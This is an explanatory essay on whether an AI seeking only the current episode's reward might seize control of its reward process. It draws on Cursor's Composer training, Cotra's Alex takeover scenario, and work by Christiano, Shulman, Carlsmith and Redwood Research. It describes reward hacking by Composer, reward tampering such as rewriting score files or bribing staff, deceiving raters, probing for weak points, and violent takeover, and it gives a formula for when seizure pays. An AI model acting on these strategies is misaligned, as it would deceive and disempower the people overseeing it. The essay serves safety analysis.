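# Could an AI that wants only this episode's reward seize control of its reward process?

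## Reward, episodes and what a short-sighted AI wants

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its attempts at a task and changing the program so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score is called the reward. Companies use this method to teach large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to carry out tasks after the models have learned to predict text. The reward may come from people who judge a model's work, from a second model trained to imitate their judgements, or from software that checks the result.

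Several writers on AI safety have described a model that comes out of this training wanting reward itself, but only for the current task. "Wanting" here means being goal-directed. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, counts a system as goal-directed if it uses a picture of the world to make and carry out plans towards some objective. A reward-wanting model would have no goals for the distant future, but writers disagree about whether it could still be dangerous.

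### From an attempt to a changed model

Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI model, has published accounts of its training, so its coding model, Composer, is a convenient example.

Training begins with a problem, such as a bug report, and a copy of the code that contains the bug. As Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it, the model works in a container, an isolated environment for running code, where it can read and edit files, run commands and search the web. It takes a series of actions and gets a response to each. The final state of the files counts as the result.

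Then a grader scores the result. Cursor rewards code that is correct, succinct and follows good engineering practice, and it also rewards style and communication. It penalizes the model for writing a to-do list and leaving items undone, and for length. The length penalty rises steeply at first and then flattens, so that the model answers easy requests quickly but can still think for a long time about hard ones.

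Developers commonly score correctness by running unit tests, small programs that feed the new code an input and check the output. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call the all-or-nothing version, which rewards an attempt only if it passes every test, "a standard recipe" for training software agents. The obvious alternative is to set the reward to the share of tests passed, so a program that passes nine tests out of ten gets 0.9 instead of 0. Either way the reward depends on the tests alone, and tests are an imperfect stand-in for good code. Xu and colleagues point out that a hundred trivial tests may cover a function that one hard test would cover as well.

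The mathematics of the aim is short. In the notation of *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), slightly abridged, it reads

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ]

where x is a programming problem, y is a program that the model writes for it, R is the reward for that pair, and θ stands for the model's weights, the huge set of numbers that fixes how it behaves. E means the average over many problems and many attempts. Training looks for weights that make this average as high as possible. On paper R is a fixed function, out of anyone's reach. In a data centre it is a program on some machine, and its output sits in some file.

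That output often waits before it is used, because Cursor, like others, runs the attempts and the training on separate machines. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for another language model in which finished attempts collect in a buffer and software filters them. The software screens for attempts that scored badly for reasons unrelated to the model's work, such as a container crash. It also rejects attempts if too little of their text is recent enough to train on.

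Last, the training software changes the weights. Cursor has the model make a group of attempts at each problem and compares them. Suppose two attempts out of eight pass all the tests and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The group's average is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. The software then shifts the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more probable and the steps in the failures less probable, and a great many such shifts produce a different model.

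People can take the place of the tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge a model's answers, and developers often train a reward model on those judgements to score other answers. Cursor does something similar with its customers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop in which the editor records how users respond to Composer's work, data pipelines turn the responses into reward, and training software adjusts the model's weights. Cursor's staff then evaluate the new version and release it if it has not got worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

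Carlsmith divides the reward process into a record of the behaviour, an evaluation of that record by a grader (a person, a program or a model), a stored score, and an update to the weights. The reward channel is only the part that sets, sends and stores the score. The people who run the system oversee the whole process, and can inspect a score, throw it out or stop the training.

A fault in any step of the reward process can teach a model unintended behavior. Cursor at first discarded attempts in which its model Composer called a tool incorrectly. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the low score. The grader worked correctly, but the rule that selected which attempts reached it was faulty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Reward hacking is getting a good score, or avoiding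 a bad one, in a way the designers did not intend. Reward tampering goes further and changes the reward process itself, for example if a model opened the file that holds its score and wrote in a better one.

### How long an episode lasts

An episode is the stretch of activity over which training scores a model and adjusts it based on that score. A single attempt at fixing a bug is often one episode. Long tasks produce more text than Cursor's model Composer can take in at once, so it writes itself a summary and continues from there, sometimes several times. Cursor applies the final reward to everything the model wrote along the way, including the summaries, so the whole chain is one episode.

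An episode can also be smaller than a single transcript. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. If a model does a piece of work and then checks it for mistakes, and the check earns its own reward, the check is a separate episode. Several transcripts that share one reward form a single episode.

Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time beyond which the model could ignore every consequence of its actions without being penalised by training. Suppose that training runs from 1 January to 1 July. No update can respond to anything that happens after 1 July, so the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months. It can be far shorter. If the score arrives after ten minutes, and nothing that happens later affects how the software adjusts the model for that attempt,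 then training only pushes the model to care about those ten minutes.

He distinguishes this from the intuitive episode, the unit a developer would naturally call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The two often coincide. Carlsmith worries that people will assume they do, and be reassured by a short episode when training in fact rewards looking further ahead. In his example, an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the agent that acts the next day. If a day is the incentivized episode, the agent should learn to take the point. He reports experiments from 2020 in which David Krueger and colleagues tried this on very simple agents. Agents trained with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes Cursor's, did learn to take it. But two of the five agents trained with Q-learning, another common method, learned to give almost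 90 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had set the method to ignore reward from later days.

Developers can also lengthen the incentivized episode without meaning to. If they train many copies of a model on a series of games and keep whichever does best in the final game, they favour, at least weakly, a model that gives up points early on to do well at the end. User feedback lengthens the episode too. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Jackson and colleagues expect that users will come back only every few hours, or less often, as tasks grow. On Carlsmith's definition, the episode runs at least until the user responds, well after the model has finished writing. He thinks a short incentivized episode may well be the default for some training methods, but he calls his understanding of this hazy and recommends examining each training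 process in detail.

The definition also leaves open what training produces. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might end up wanting coins within those ten minutes, or wanting as many coins as possible forever. Both could earn the same reward, in which case the training signal would not distinguish them.

### Four models that can score alike

Four models given Composer's kind of task may all score well if the tests are sound, and a developer who saw only the scores could not tell which was which. Now suppose one test is faulty and passes only a wrong answer.

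A model that wants the task done repairs the code and lets the faulty test fail. It is close to what Carlsmith calls a "training saint", a model whose goal is what the reward process is meant to reward, in this case working code. He admits that the line between the thing rewarded and the process that rewards it can blur, as it does with a test suite. He compares such a model to an engineer who tries to make good widgets and gets good performance reviews as a result.

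A model that hacks rewards out of habit writes the wrong answer that a test requires straight into the program, because doing so made stubborn tests pass in training. It need not know that a reward exists. Another of Composer's quirks may also have been a habit. The model began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues describe this as something the model recognised, but a reflex would produce the same behaviour. Redwood Research distinguishes such habits from reward-seeking and suspects they are less dangerous, because they involve less ambition and may break down in unfamiliar situations.

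An episode-reward seeker may write in the same wrong answer because it understands how the grader works and wants the score. If it is shown a better route to the score, it will take that one. Carlsmith calls such a model a "reward-on-the-episode seeker" and compares it to an engineer who values good performance reviews for their own sake. One such model might care about how its behaviour looks in the record, another about the grader's verdict and another about a number in a database, and Carlsmith thinks they might behave very differently in new situations. In Redwood Research's example, a model that wants the reward actually used to adjust its weights would exploit a bug that let it overwrite that number, even if the tests failed and the logged score stayed low.

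A schemer also studies the grader, and during training it may act just like the episode-reward seeker. Both are playing the training game, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's term for knowingly doing whatever scores best, even where that departs from what the trainers intend. But the schemer wants a good score as a means to gaining power later, which it would use for some goal beyond the episode. Carlsmith imagines an engineer who longs to compose music and whose brain is wired to a machine that keeps adjusting it towards better widget-making. The engineer might make excellent widgets in the hope that the machine will leave the desire to compose alone.

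Real models would probably have a mix of these motives, but the pure cases are easier to reason about. Whether training tends to produce an episode-reward seeker at all is a separate question.

### Why a short horizon looks safe

An AI that wants only this episode's reward looks almost harmless compared with a schemer. It gains nothing by hiding a back door in today's code for a later model to use, or by behaving well for months until an opportunity comes. It also has no reason to protect its future self from retraining, since an update that removes its desire for reward will come after the only episode it cares about.

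This short-sightedness has some practical advantages for developers. If they put such a model in an episode where bad behaviour earns a high reward, and it knows this, it should behave badly openly, even though they will then retrain it. Carlsmith calls this an honest test, and a schemer could pass one by continuing to behave well. Redwood Research cautions that the model may not believe that bad behaviour will be rewarded. An episode-reward seeker also has no motive to hide what it can do on a task that people can check. If it is asked to break into a particular computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen, it will try its best, because people can see whether the banana appears. A schemer might want to hide that it can do this.

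An AI with a modest aim also has little to gain from conquest. Carlsmith contrasts an AI that must maximise paperclips across all of space and time with one that must make between three and five paperclips by five o'clock today. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly describes many fitness-seeking AIs as easy to satisfy, because people could often give them nearly everything they want while giving up very little and staying in charge.

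These reassurances are strongest when the model's best way to get reward is to do the task, or to cheat on it in some small way. But an honest attempt may fail, and the people in charge may notice a cheat and correct the score. A sufficiently capable model might have a surer option, which is to seize control of the reward process from the people who run it and keep them from taking it back. Seizure would require no goal beyond the episode, only a high reward and a wish to be certain of getting it. Carlsmith finds schemers more frightening, but he thinks an episode-reward seeker would seize control if it had the chance and the reward was higher. Redwood Research expects that, at some level of capability, force will become the most reliable way to get even something modest. If taking control is the best way to secure this episode's reward, a short horizon may not be reassuring.

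## A scenario: from pleasing human raters to seizing the reward

In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, described how a company could lose control of an AI by training it with ordinary methods. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, she imagines a company, Magma, training a single model, Alex, to do a scientist's work. Magma gives Alex many kinds of difficult task and rewards it based on people's judgements of its work and automatic measures such as the score in a game. Cotra calls this method human feedback on diverse tasks. She thinks it would more likely than not lead to a takeover, meaning an uprising or coup by AI systems, if three assumptions held.

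The first assumption is that companies race to train the most powerful models they can and don't stop before those models could defeat all of humanity. The second is that training with human feedback on diverse tasks eventually produces AI that can advance science by itself, with larger models and harder tasks but no new method. The third is that companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day but take only the most obvious steps to prevent a takeover.

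Cotra asks what would happen if companies took no special precautions, but she doesn't claim that they will race forward or neglect the risk. She starts with this question because she had found that conversations about AI takeover tended to shift to how people would respond to warning signs. She does suspect that competition could make companies race in practice, and that the least careful of them would then set the standard. She calls it plausible that human feedback scales far, but she doesn't argue for it.

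She also says that the story is very unlikely to come true in exactly this form. She expected progress to be slower, with many specialised models sharing the work and learning on the job for years. She describes one company and one model because that is easier to explain, and she thinks the argument would mostly carry over to messier settings. The main exception she sees is a world with other models almost as capable as Alex, because those models might supervise Alex better than people could.

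### How Magma trains Alex

Alex first learns to predict text and video, and then to copy what people do at a computer. It sees images of the screen and presses keys. Magma then trains Alex with reinforcement learning, and might reward it for solving a mathematics problem quickly, writing fast software with few bugs, or giving business advice that sounds sensible and works when people follow it.

Training pushes Alex to maximise the sum of its rewards up to the end of the current episode, which could be long. Cotra imagines an episode in which Alex investigates an odd phenomenon, comes up with hypotheses, runs experiments, settles on an explanation and writes a paper.

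Magma wants Alex to behave well, too. Its staff mark Alex down for deceit and harmful advice. When they notice a bad habit, they build situations that tempt Alex into it, penalise it for giving in, and then test it on situations it hasn't seen. In some games, for instance, they might give Alex a chance to cheat without its opponent noticing, and score a win by cheating far below an honest loss. Cotra expects this to work well enough that eventually none of Magma's tests will catch Alex doing anything wrong.

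### Why honesty loses points

By this stage Alex knows a lot about how Magma scores it. Many of its tasks involve working with people, and it learns from their feedback what they like and what they fail to notice. Magma also wants Alex to do AI research, and Alex could hardly automate the training of models without understanding how people train them. Cotra compares Alex to a student of English who knows how a professor's politics affect the way he or she marks essays.

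Raters make mistakes, and a capable model can predict some of them. Cotra imagines that the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get a higher score by hiding this than by announcing it. She expects Magma's raters to have mistaken beliefs too, which they would think it dangerous or immoral to contradict. An Alex that always told the truth would lose points whenever one of these beliefs came up.

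In another of her examples, Alex manages Magma's supply chain. It can improve the chain's day-to-day efficiency, which the raters see, while leaving the chain more vulnerable to a rare but very costly shortage, which they tend to overlook. An Alex that refused this trade-off, or explained it frankly, would look like a worse manager.

If training includes enough cases like these, Alex scores best by playing the training game, behaving well wherever the raters would notice and misleading them where that raises its score. She thinks it would be rash to assume that a training method powerful enough to produce a great scientist would reliably favour an honest model when a dishonest one scores higher. Her examples make a good case that dishonesty would sometimes score higher, but whether training would produce a model that looks for such cases is a separate question, as she recognises.

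She doesn't think this behaviour would do much damage in Magma's lab. Students, consultants and advertisers often flatter and mislead people, and people don't generally regard them as a threat to civilisation. She worries about what the same strategy would lead Alex to do once it had more power.

Alex might also bypass the raters' judgement altogether, which would be reward tampering. In the *Appendices* to the post, on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra points out that Alex's score is a number that passes through Magma's computers. Alex might correct its wrong predictions in the log before a rater read them, alter the rating website so that a click on "thumbs down" stored a "thumbs up", or even bribe an employee.

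Cotra isn't sure how often Alex would try such things in the lab, because Magma might find out later, replace the score with a very low one and retrain Alex. She suggests that a model that cares about short-term reward may try anyway, while one that cares about something longer-term may not. If so, developers would be more likely to catch the short-sighted model.

### Why better raters change the game without ending it

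Magma could hire more careful raters. In one version, Alex answers questions from 9-year-olds while 12-year-olds judge whether its answers were honest, then answers the 12-year-olds while 15-year-olds judge, and so on. Alex might learn that someone better informed is always checking, and conclude that it should tell the truth.

Cotra grants that this would prevent some kinds of deceit, but Alex would know that Magma cannot keep finding wiser raters forever. For any episode, there is some best panel of raters that Magma could plausibly employ. Alex can act as if that panel were always judging it, and exploit only the mistakes that even that panel would make. If the Church had chosen its most brilliant scholars as raters, Alex would still have had a reason not to say that the Earth orbits the Sun.

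Using a wide variety of raters has a similar effect. Magma might hope that the raters' biases would cancel out, and Cotra thinks Alex might deceive people less often if it didn't know who was judging. But Alex could still look for clues about a rater's politics or knowledge, and flattery works on most people. Variety also makes simple habits such as "do something reasonable" less effective, and gives Alex more practice at working out from scratch what will score highest.

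Magma could also ask Alex to justify what it does. This would work well in mathematics, where a rater can check a proof. In economics or public policy, raters have to weigh looser arguments, and the most persuasive argument isn't always the correct one.

Suppose that Magma somehow removed every case in which deceit earned more reward than honesty. Honesty and playing the training game would then earn the same reward. Cotra suspects that training would still be more likely to produce a model that plays the game than an honest one, but she doesn't defend this. Her argument is strongest against the view that better ratings would be enough. We can learn less from it about how much harm the remaining deceit would do, since an Alex that misled people only where the best experts were wrong would be fairly honest most of the time.

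### Out of the lab

Once Alex passes its tests, Magma connects hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions of copies of it to the internet and puts them to work on computer chips, robots and AI software. Magma keeps training Alex on how well these copies perform.

Each copy can read thousands of pages in a few minutes, and much of its work leads to more or better copies. Better chips can run more copies, profits can go toward more chips, and AI research makes each copy more capable. Cotra compares the staff watching this to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened from then to 2022.

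People still decide the rewards, but they can no longer judge the work piece by piece. They couldn't say, for example, how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make this quarter. But they can see whether profits are rising and whether people seem better off, so they base the rewards on these crude signs.

At first Alex's old strategy of giving people roughly what they want, and manipulating them where it can, still works. But people who control the score will sometimes give less than the maximum, and the copies have a better chance of taking that control as they become more powerful. Cotra argues that at some point seizing control has a higher expected reward than carrying on with the task. The copies then take over whatever sets the reward, which might be a data centre or a group of people, and defend it, killing people if necessary. She expects a similar ending if Alex wants something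 other than reward. She also thinks that if Magma punished an early attempt, Alex would mostly learn to be patient.

Cotra argues that Alex's behaviour is a case of generalising well, not a malfunction. Engineers usually worry that a model will do badly in conditions unlike those it trained in, as when a program that learned to recognise objects in well-lit photographs fails on dark ones. Alex learned to get high rewards in the lab and keeps getting them in the outside world, where the best way to do so is a coup. Larger models with broader training usually generalise better, so this problem should get worse as models grow, even though many ordinary safety problems should shrink.

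The claim assumes that Alex learned to maximise reward, in which case a coup would be a successful use of its skills. If Alex instead learned to do good research and please the people it works for, a coup would be a strange departure from what it learned, though its lab scores could be the same in both cases.

### Christiano's world of good news

Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman have told stories similar to Cotra's, and her acknowledgements credit both. She says that Christiano influenced her views on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, more than anyone else, and that Shulman introduced her to many of the key arguments in the post. The three accounts are therefore better read as one line of thought among colleagues than as independent support for the same conclusion.

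Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, published in 2021, a year before Cotra's, describes AIs that run factories, manage investments and design weapons for many companies and governments. The economy becomes so complicated that people can judge the AIs only by results, and small failures soon follow. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme because the balance looks good. A factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never took place. In a war game, drones let the enemy capture a city and corrupt the communications so that everything there seems fine.

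People fix each of these problems by checking more carefully. They penalise the adviser when the fraud comes to light, install more cameras and audit the auditors. The AIs learn that their results must look good not only now but also next year, so each repair gives them a reason to plan further ahead. Eventually the AIs build and run most of the system that detects problems, and nobody else understands it. Then they tamper with the sensors, seize the data centres and permanently replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

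Cotra and Christiano both describe people who lose the ability to follow the AIs' work, and AIs that end up seizing the process that judges them. But Christiano thinks the people in his scenario handle AI more competently than real societies would, and they still fail. Unlike Cotra's AIs, his want the world to look good to people over the long run, so they have to deceive or disable every camera and human observer.

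Christiano mentions a variant in which a model cares only about the data that goes into training some copy of itself, which is closer to an episode-reward seeker. Such a model would need to seize only the machines it runs on, and he expects that it would usually fail people somewhat earlier. He presents neither version as a forecast, and guesses that the main story is around the 10th to 20th percentile for how hard alignment turns out to be, how well society copes and how badly things end.

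Christiano returned to the subject in a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, where he referred to Cotra's argument and described a range of ways to get an undeserved reward. At the mild end, a model flatters the person judging it. In more serious cases, it writes code that breaks the tests or leaves false logs. It might replace the software that engineers use to connect to a server, so that they see nothing wrong when they investigate. At the extreme, AI systems disempower humanity together so that nobody can go back and change the scores.

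He doesn't expect models to work through these steps in order, because people would probably notice the intermediate steps and give them low ratings. He put the probability of such outcomes at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely. He also said that if the problem is real, experiments will probably show it clearly in advance.

Cotra is less confident about that. A model that has learned to be good and a model that is waiting for a chance to seize control would both pass the same tests, so optimists and pessimists could draw opposite conclusions from the same results for years. She doubted that she could learn much from experiments on 2022 models. She compared them to aliens' experiments on mice to find out whether to fear an approaching human spaceship.

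### Shulman's doubts about the motive

Shulman, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, made the same argument about reward when he discussed her post on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in June 2023. While people control an AI's rewards and its computers, it behaves well, because training would change it if it didn't. Once the AI can take control of the reward process, that constraint disappears. He compares this to King Lear, who gives his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him and finds out how they feel about him once he has no power left.

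He also agrees that honesty can lower the AI's score. One of his examples is the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle whose correct answer many people refuse to believe. If a rater marks the right answer wrong, training pushes the AI slightly toward telling people what they want to hear.

Shulman doubts, however, that training has to produce a model that plays the training game. He says an AI that stays honest when it could hack its servers and set its own score has, in a sense, failed to generalise. He finds this encouraging because people fail in the same way. The brain's learning system would strongly reinforce the use of a drug that hijacked it completely, yet many people don't want to take such a drug. They care about their children, not only about feeling that their children are well. So he thinks a mind shaped by reward can end up wanting things in the world, and that researchers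 could test which kinds of training lead to which motives. In his view, the coup in Cotra's story would follow from one of the motives Alex might learn.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the second part of the interview, Shulman puts the chance of a forcible takeover by AIs with any motive at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. Cotra's "more likely than not" applies only if her three assumptions hold, so the two figures don't conflict. Shulman worries that there will be very little time to solve the problem once AI speeds up its own development. But he also stresses how hard it would be to plan a coup while people can still inspect and retrain the conspirators. Unlike any human conspiracy so far, the AIs would have to do well every time someone checked their work, including their work designing defences against an AI rebellion.

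### The story in late 2026

Some of what Cotra imagined is now normal. AI companies use agents for part of their own research and programming, and let them work for hours without a person approving each step. Training also continues after release, as with Cursor's coding model. This is closer to the gradual, continuous training Cotra actually expected than to the sharp break between lab and deployment in her story.

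The rest of the scenario has not happened. People still choose the goals of the research and decide whether to keep the results. No population of AI scientists has advanced science centuries beyond what humans have achieved, and no model has seized its reward process and kept its developers from taking it back. Under Cotra's argument, a model like Alex would behave well until it had a good chance of seizing control, so the absence of a takeover is weak evidence against the argument and better evidence that models do not yet have that chance.

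Alex in Cotra's story also differs from a model that wants only this episode's reward. Magma trains Alex on the reward it collects before the current episode ends, but Alex gathers power, waits for the right moment to take over, and then keeps its reward high indefinitely. A model that wanted only this episode's reward would have no use for power or reward that came after the episode. Cotra notes that dividing long tasks into shorter episodes may reduce the risk that a model seeks power.

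In his talk, Christiano said that if an AI wanted only to control its computer for 30 seconds, people would see strange but local failures, which would be useful evidence. Such a model might ruin a server, but it wouldn't need to take power from anyone.

For this to lead to a catastrophe, a short-sighted model would need a reason to take control of much more than one computer, and enough time to do it. Thirty seconds would rarely be enough, but an episode as long as Alex's research project might be.

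## When taking control pays better than doing the task

In Cotra's story, Alex attempts a coup because permanent control over its rewards would let it give itself the maximum. It can't always get the maximum while people decide its rewards, because training only works if better results earn more, and because people sometimes mark good work down by mistake. As the copies of Alex become more capable, a coup becomes more likely to succeed, until attempting one offers more expected reward than continuing to please people.

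The words "permanent" and "at all times" fit Alex, but an episode-reward seeker cares about only the current episode's reward, and parts of the argument are weaker in that case.

### The argument for a single episode

Controlling the reward process still gives the model the maximum reward, provided it keeps control until this episode's reward is final. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds. The agent finds that it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction. This tampering becomes a seizure of control if the agent keeps people from changing the function back. An AI that wants only this episode's reward loses nothing it cares about if people restore the function after the training software has used the score.

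Other versions of the argument depend more heavily on the future. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that reward tampering is the rational choice for an agent intent on maximising reward, because the agent could then collect the maximum at every moment, forever. Such an agent would want to protect itself and secure a reliable supply of electricity and spare parts, which could mean controlling much of human society. An episode-reward seeker gains nothing from securing supplies for after the episode. The most it can gain by tampering is the difference between the reward it expects on this task and the highest reward the task can give.

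That smaller gain can still be a motive. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes an agent that maximises only the current episode's reward, but the design also keeps the agent in a box so that power over the outside world is useless to it. Without such a setup, according to the paper, an agent trained by reward has an incentive to take over its reward whenever it can make success probable.

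Whether control gives the model what it wants also depends on which kind of reward it wants. Carlsmith distinguishes a model that cares about the output of a physical process from one that cares about what some ideal or past set of graders would think of its work. Taking over today's computers wouldn't change what the graders of 2023 would have thought. He suspects that training favours models that care about the current process, because a model that kept aiming at an old process would lose reward when the process changed. The rest of the argument applies to those models.

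Cotra's claim that people can't always give the maximum reward is about many rewards, but an episode-reward seeker cares about only one. Developers need problems that the model sometimes fails, because if all of Cursor's attempts at a problem earn 1, none is better than average and the training software doesn't change the weights. But in some episodes, such as one that asks for a spelling mistake to be fixed, the model may still be nearly certain of a perfect score.

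As a model becomes more capable, a seizure becomes more likely to succeed, as Cotra says, but the model also gets better at its tasks. A model that solves one problem in twenty this year might solve nine in ten next year, and would then have much more to lose from a failed seizure. The companies in Cotra's scenario keep giving their models harder tasks, which would lower the expected reward for honest work again. If they didn't, that reward might stay higher than the expected reward for seizing control for a long time.

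### The seizure threshold

A formula makes these trade-offs easier to see. Let h be the reward that the model expects if it carries on with the task, M the maximum reward, and f the reward it gets after a failed attempt at seizure. Let p be the chance that its control holds until the reward is final, which depends on what it would have to control and for how long. An attempt then brings M with probability p and f with probability 1 − p, so it has a higher expected reward than the task when

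pM + (1 − p)f > h

which is the same as

p > (h − f) / (M − f).

The right-hand side is the seizure threshold. The table works it out for a task with a maximum reward of 1.

| Expected reward from the task (h) | Reward after a failed attempt (f) | Seizure threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | −1 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | −1 | 0.525 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a successful seizure gives a reward of 1 and a failed one gives 0. A model that expects 0.9 from honest work would then need a better than 90 per cent chance of success to expect more reward from trying to seize control. A model that expects only 0.05 from its task would need a better than 5 per cent chance. If the developers score failed attempts at −1, the first model's threshold rises to 95 per cent.

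The last row describes a task that the model can't do, scored by a grader that gives 0 both for honest failure and for cheating that it catches. Any chance of successfully taking control then scores better on average than trying the task honestly. All-or-nothing tests can easily produce this situation because an honest failure already gets the lowest possible score. Impossible tasks come up in practice, as they did for some AI agents in July 2026.

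Even when the average task is easy, a model may face a hopeless one. Suppose it earns 1 on nine attempts in ten and 0 on the rest, so h starts at 0.9. In a thousand attempts it fails about a hundred times, and in some of those it will realise well before the end that it is going to fail. Its expected reward then drops towards 0, and so does the threshold. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research expects that a short-sighted reward-seeker might make brazen attempts to rescue an episode that is going badly. By then it also has less time left, which lowers p, so these attempts may often be poor.

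The reward after a failed attempt matters as much as the reward for the task. Suppose a model tries to open the file that holds its score, gets an error message and goes back to fixing the bug. If nobody notices, it has lost a little time and might still expect 0.8. Its threshold is then 0.5, and it would be 0 if the failed attempt did not reduce its expected reward. Composer's broken tool calls were a small example, since they did not reduce its reward until Cursor began to count them as failures. Full seizures are different because people would usually notice a failed attempt to lock them out of their own data centre. But a model can probe its surroundings for weak points while losing almost no reward if nobody penalises the probing.

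Developers can raise the threshold by making the penalty larger, though never all the way to 1. With h at 0.9, a penalty of −10 raises it to about 0.991, and a penalty of −100 raises it to about 0.999. The same penalty deters less when the task is nearly hopeless. With h at 0.05, a penalty of −10 gives a threshold of about 0.91. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that once an agent has replaced its reward function, people can no longer use reward to punish it. They can only penalise attempts that fail or that they see coming, so even a large penalty won't deter a model that is confident enough of succeeding.

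### Ambition and patience

A model with modest ambitions and a hopeless task may have more reason to seize control than a fairly ambitious model with an easy one. In the formula, a more ambitious model has a larger M because it values control more. Suppose a model with h at 0.9 and f at 0 valued control twice as much as a perfect score. Its threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. To bring the threshold down to 0.05, it would have to value control eighteen times as much. A hard enough task lowers the threshold by the same amount without any change in what the model wants.

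This comparison assumes that a successful seizure earns no more reward than a perfect score. If the reward is a number in a file, a model that controls the file might write in a million. If it valued that a million times as much as a score of 1, almost any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile. Training software often limits how much a single action can change the weights, as Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* essay mentions in another context, so an enormous score might affect training little more than an ordinary good one. That would matter to a model that wants to affect its weights, but not to one that wants a large number in the file. It is hard to predict which of these two things a model would want if it had only ever received scores between 0 and 1.

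The formula also explains why a short-sighted model might act sooner than a patient one. A model that wants reward over the next thousand episodes has the same threshold if it compares seizing control now with never doing so, and if failure would reduce its reward by the same amount in every later episode, because h, M and f all grow a thousandfold. But the patient model can also wait. If its chance of success is 50 per cent today and will be 95 per cent next year, it does better to behave well for a year and then try. An episode-reward seeker with a threshold of 0.4 should try today, because next year's opportunity is worth nothing to it.

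The punishment that Cotra expects to make Alex patient may therefore affect an episode-reward seeker differently. Such an AI, if it learns to expect a penalty, will need better odds before it tries to take control, but it won't put off an attempt for the sake of a later episode.

### When the model has little to gain

Most seizures would gain the model little. A model that expects a reward of 0.99 from doing the task, out of a maximum of 1, can gain at most 0.01 by seizing control, and if failure earns no reward, it needs a better than 99 per cent chance of success. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith discusses an AI that has to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to check repeatedly that it really made it. He points out that the plan would look much less attractive if the takeover had even a 1 per cent chance of getting the AI shut down and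 its paperclip destroyed. Such a model would also take few resources to satisfy, so people could give it the maximum reward whenever it appeared to cooperate, in which case h would equal M and the threshold would be 1.

Mallen accepts much of this and is somewhat sceptical himself that such an unambitious goal would directly motivate an AI to take over the world. But he thinks a sufficiently capable AI may still do better by enforcing the outcome it wants, which he calls outcome enforcement, than by relying on people to provide it. Providing it may take few resources, but people are unpredictable and may be in the middle of a chaotic shift in the balance of power.

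His reply also fits the formula. Suppose people promise the model a reward of 1, and it thinks they will keep the promise with probability q and otherwise give it nothing. Its expected reward from cooperating is q. If a failed seizure also gives it no reward, the model should seize control whenever p is greater than q, meaning that it trusts its own ability to hold on to the reward process more than it trusts people to keep their promise.

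Over a short episode, people may be quite trustworthy. If a program will score the work in ten minutes, a political crisis is unlikely to interfere, and the model can often predict the score by running the tests itself. Mallen's reasons are stronger for an episode lasting months, or for an AI that cares about its success over a long period, which he says would find it especially hard to trust people because they may go on to build far more powerful systems. His reply is therefore weaker for a model that wants only this episode's reward, unless the episode is long.

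It also requires an extremely capable AI. To beat a promise that people keep 99 times in 100, the AI needs a better than 99 per cent chance of holding control against everyone who wants it back. Under Cotra's argument, AI might eventually become that capable. The gain from taking control might then be tiny, but a model that strictly maximises its expected reward will take any improvement. If the model is at all reluctant to take control, or ignores small gains, the reply fails for easy tasks, though not for hopeless ones.

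Matthew Barnett makes a related objection in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He argues that wars are expensive, that other AIs and people would fight back, and that a failed takeover could end in shutdown. He thinks an AI that wanted many paperclips might do better to sell its labour lawfully and buy them. Making takeover easier wouldn't necessarily change this, since the benefits of takeover over compromise might shrink too. Another commenter replied that the assumption that takeover is easy and very likely to succeed already accounts for such expenses and risks.

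Barnett's argument works better for a patient AI than for an episode-reward seeker. An AI won't build up wealth during one coding task, so the lawful way to get its reward is usually to do the task. If it can't do the task, it has no honest way to get the reward. Losses from a fight would matter to it only if they reduced this episode's reward. But Barnett's point that others would resist applies to any AI, because resistance lowers p.

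### Can a model know its chances?

All of this assumes that the model can estimate p. Carlsmith assumes in his framework that an AI's view of its chances is at least decently calibrated, so that plans it gives a 90 per cent chance succeed about nine times in ten. A model could become well calibrated about fixing bugs, because training gives it thousands to fix, but it would have no comparable experience of seizing a data centre. With a threshold of 0.95, it would have to tell a 90 per cent chance from a 97 per cent chance for something it had never done and nobody had described accurately.

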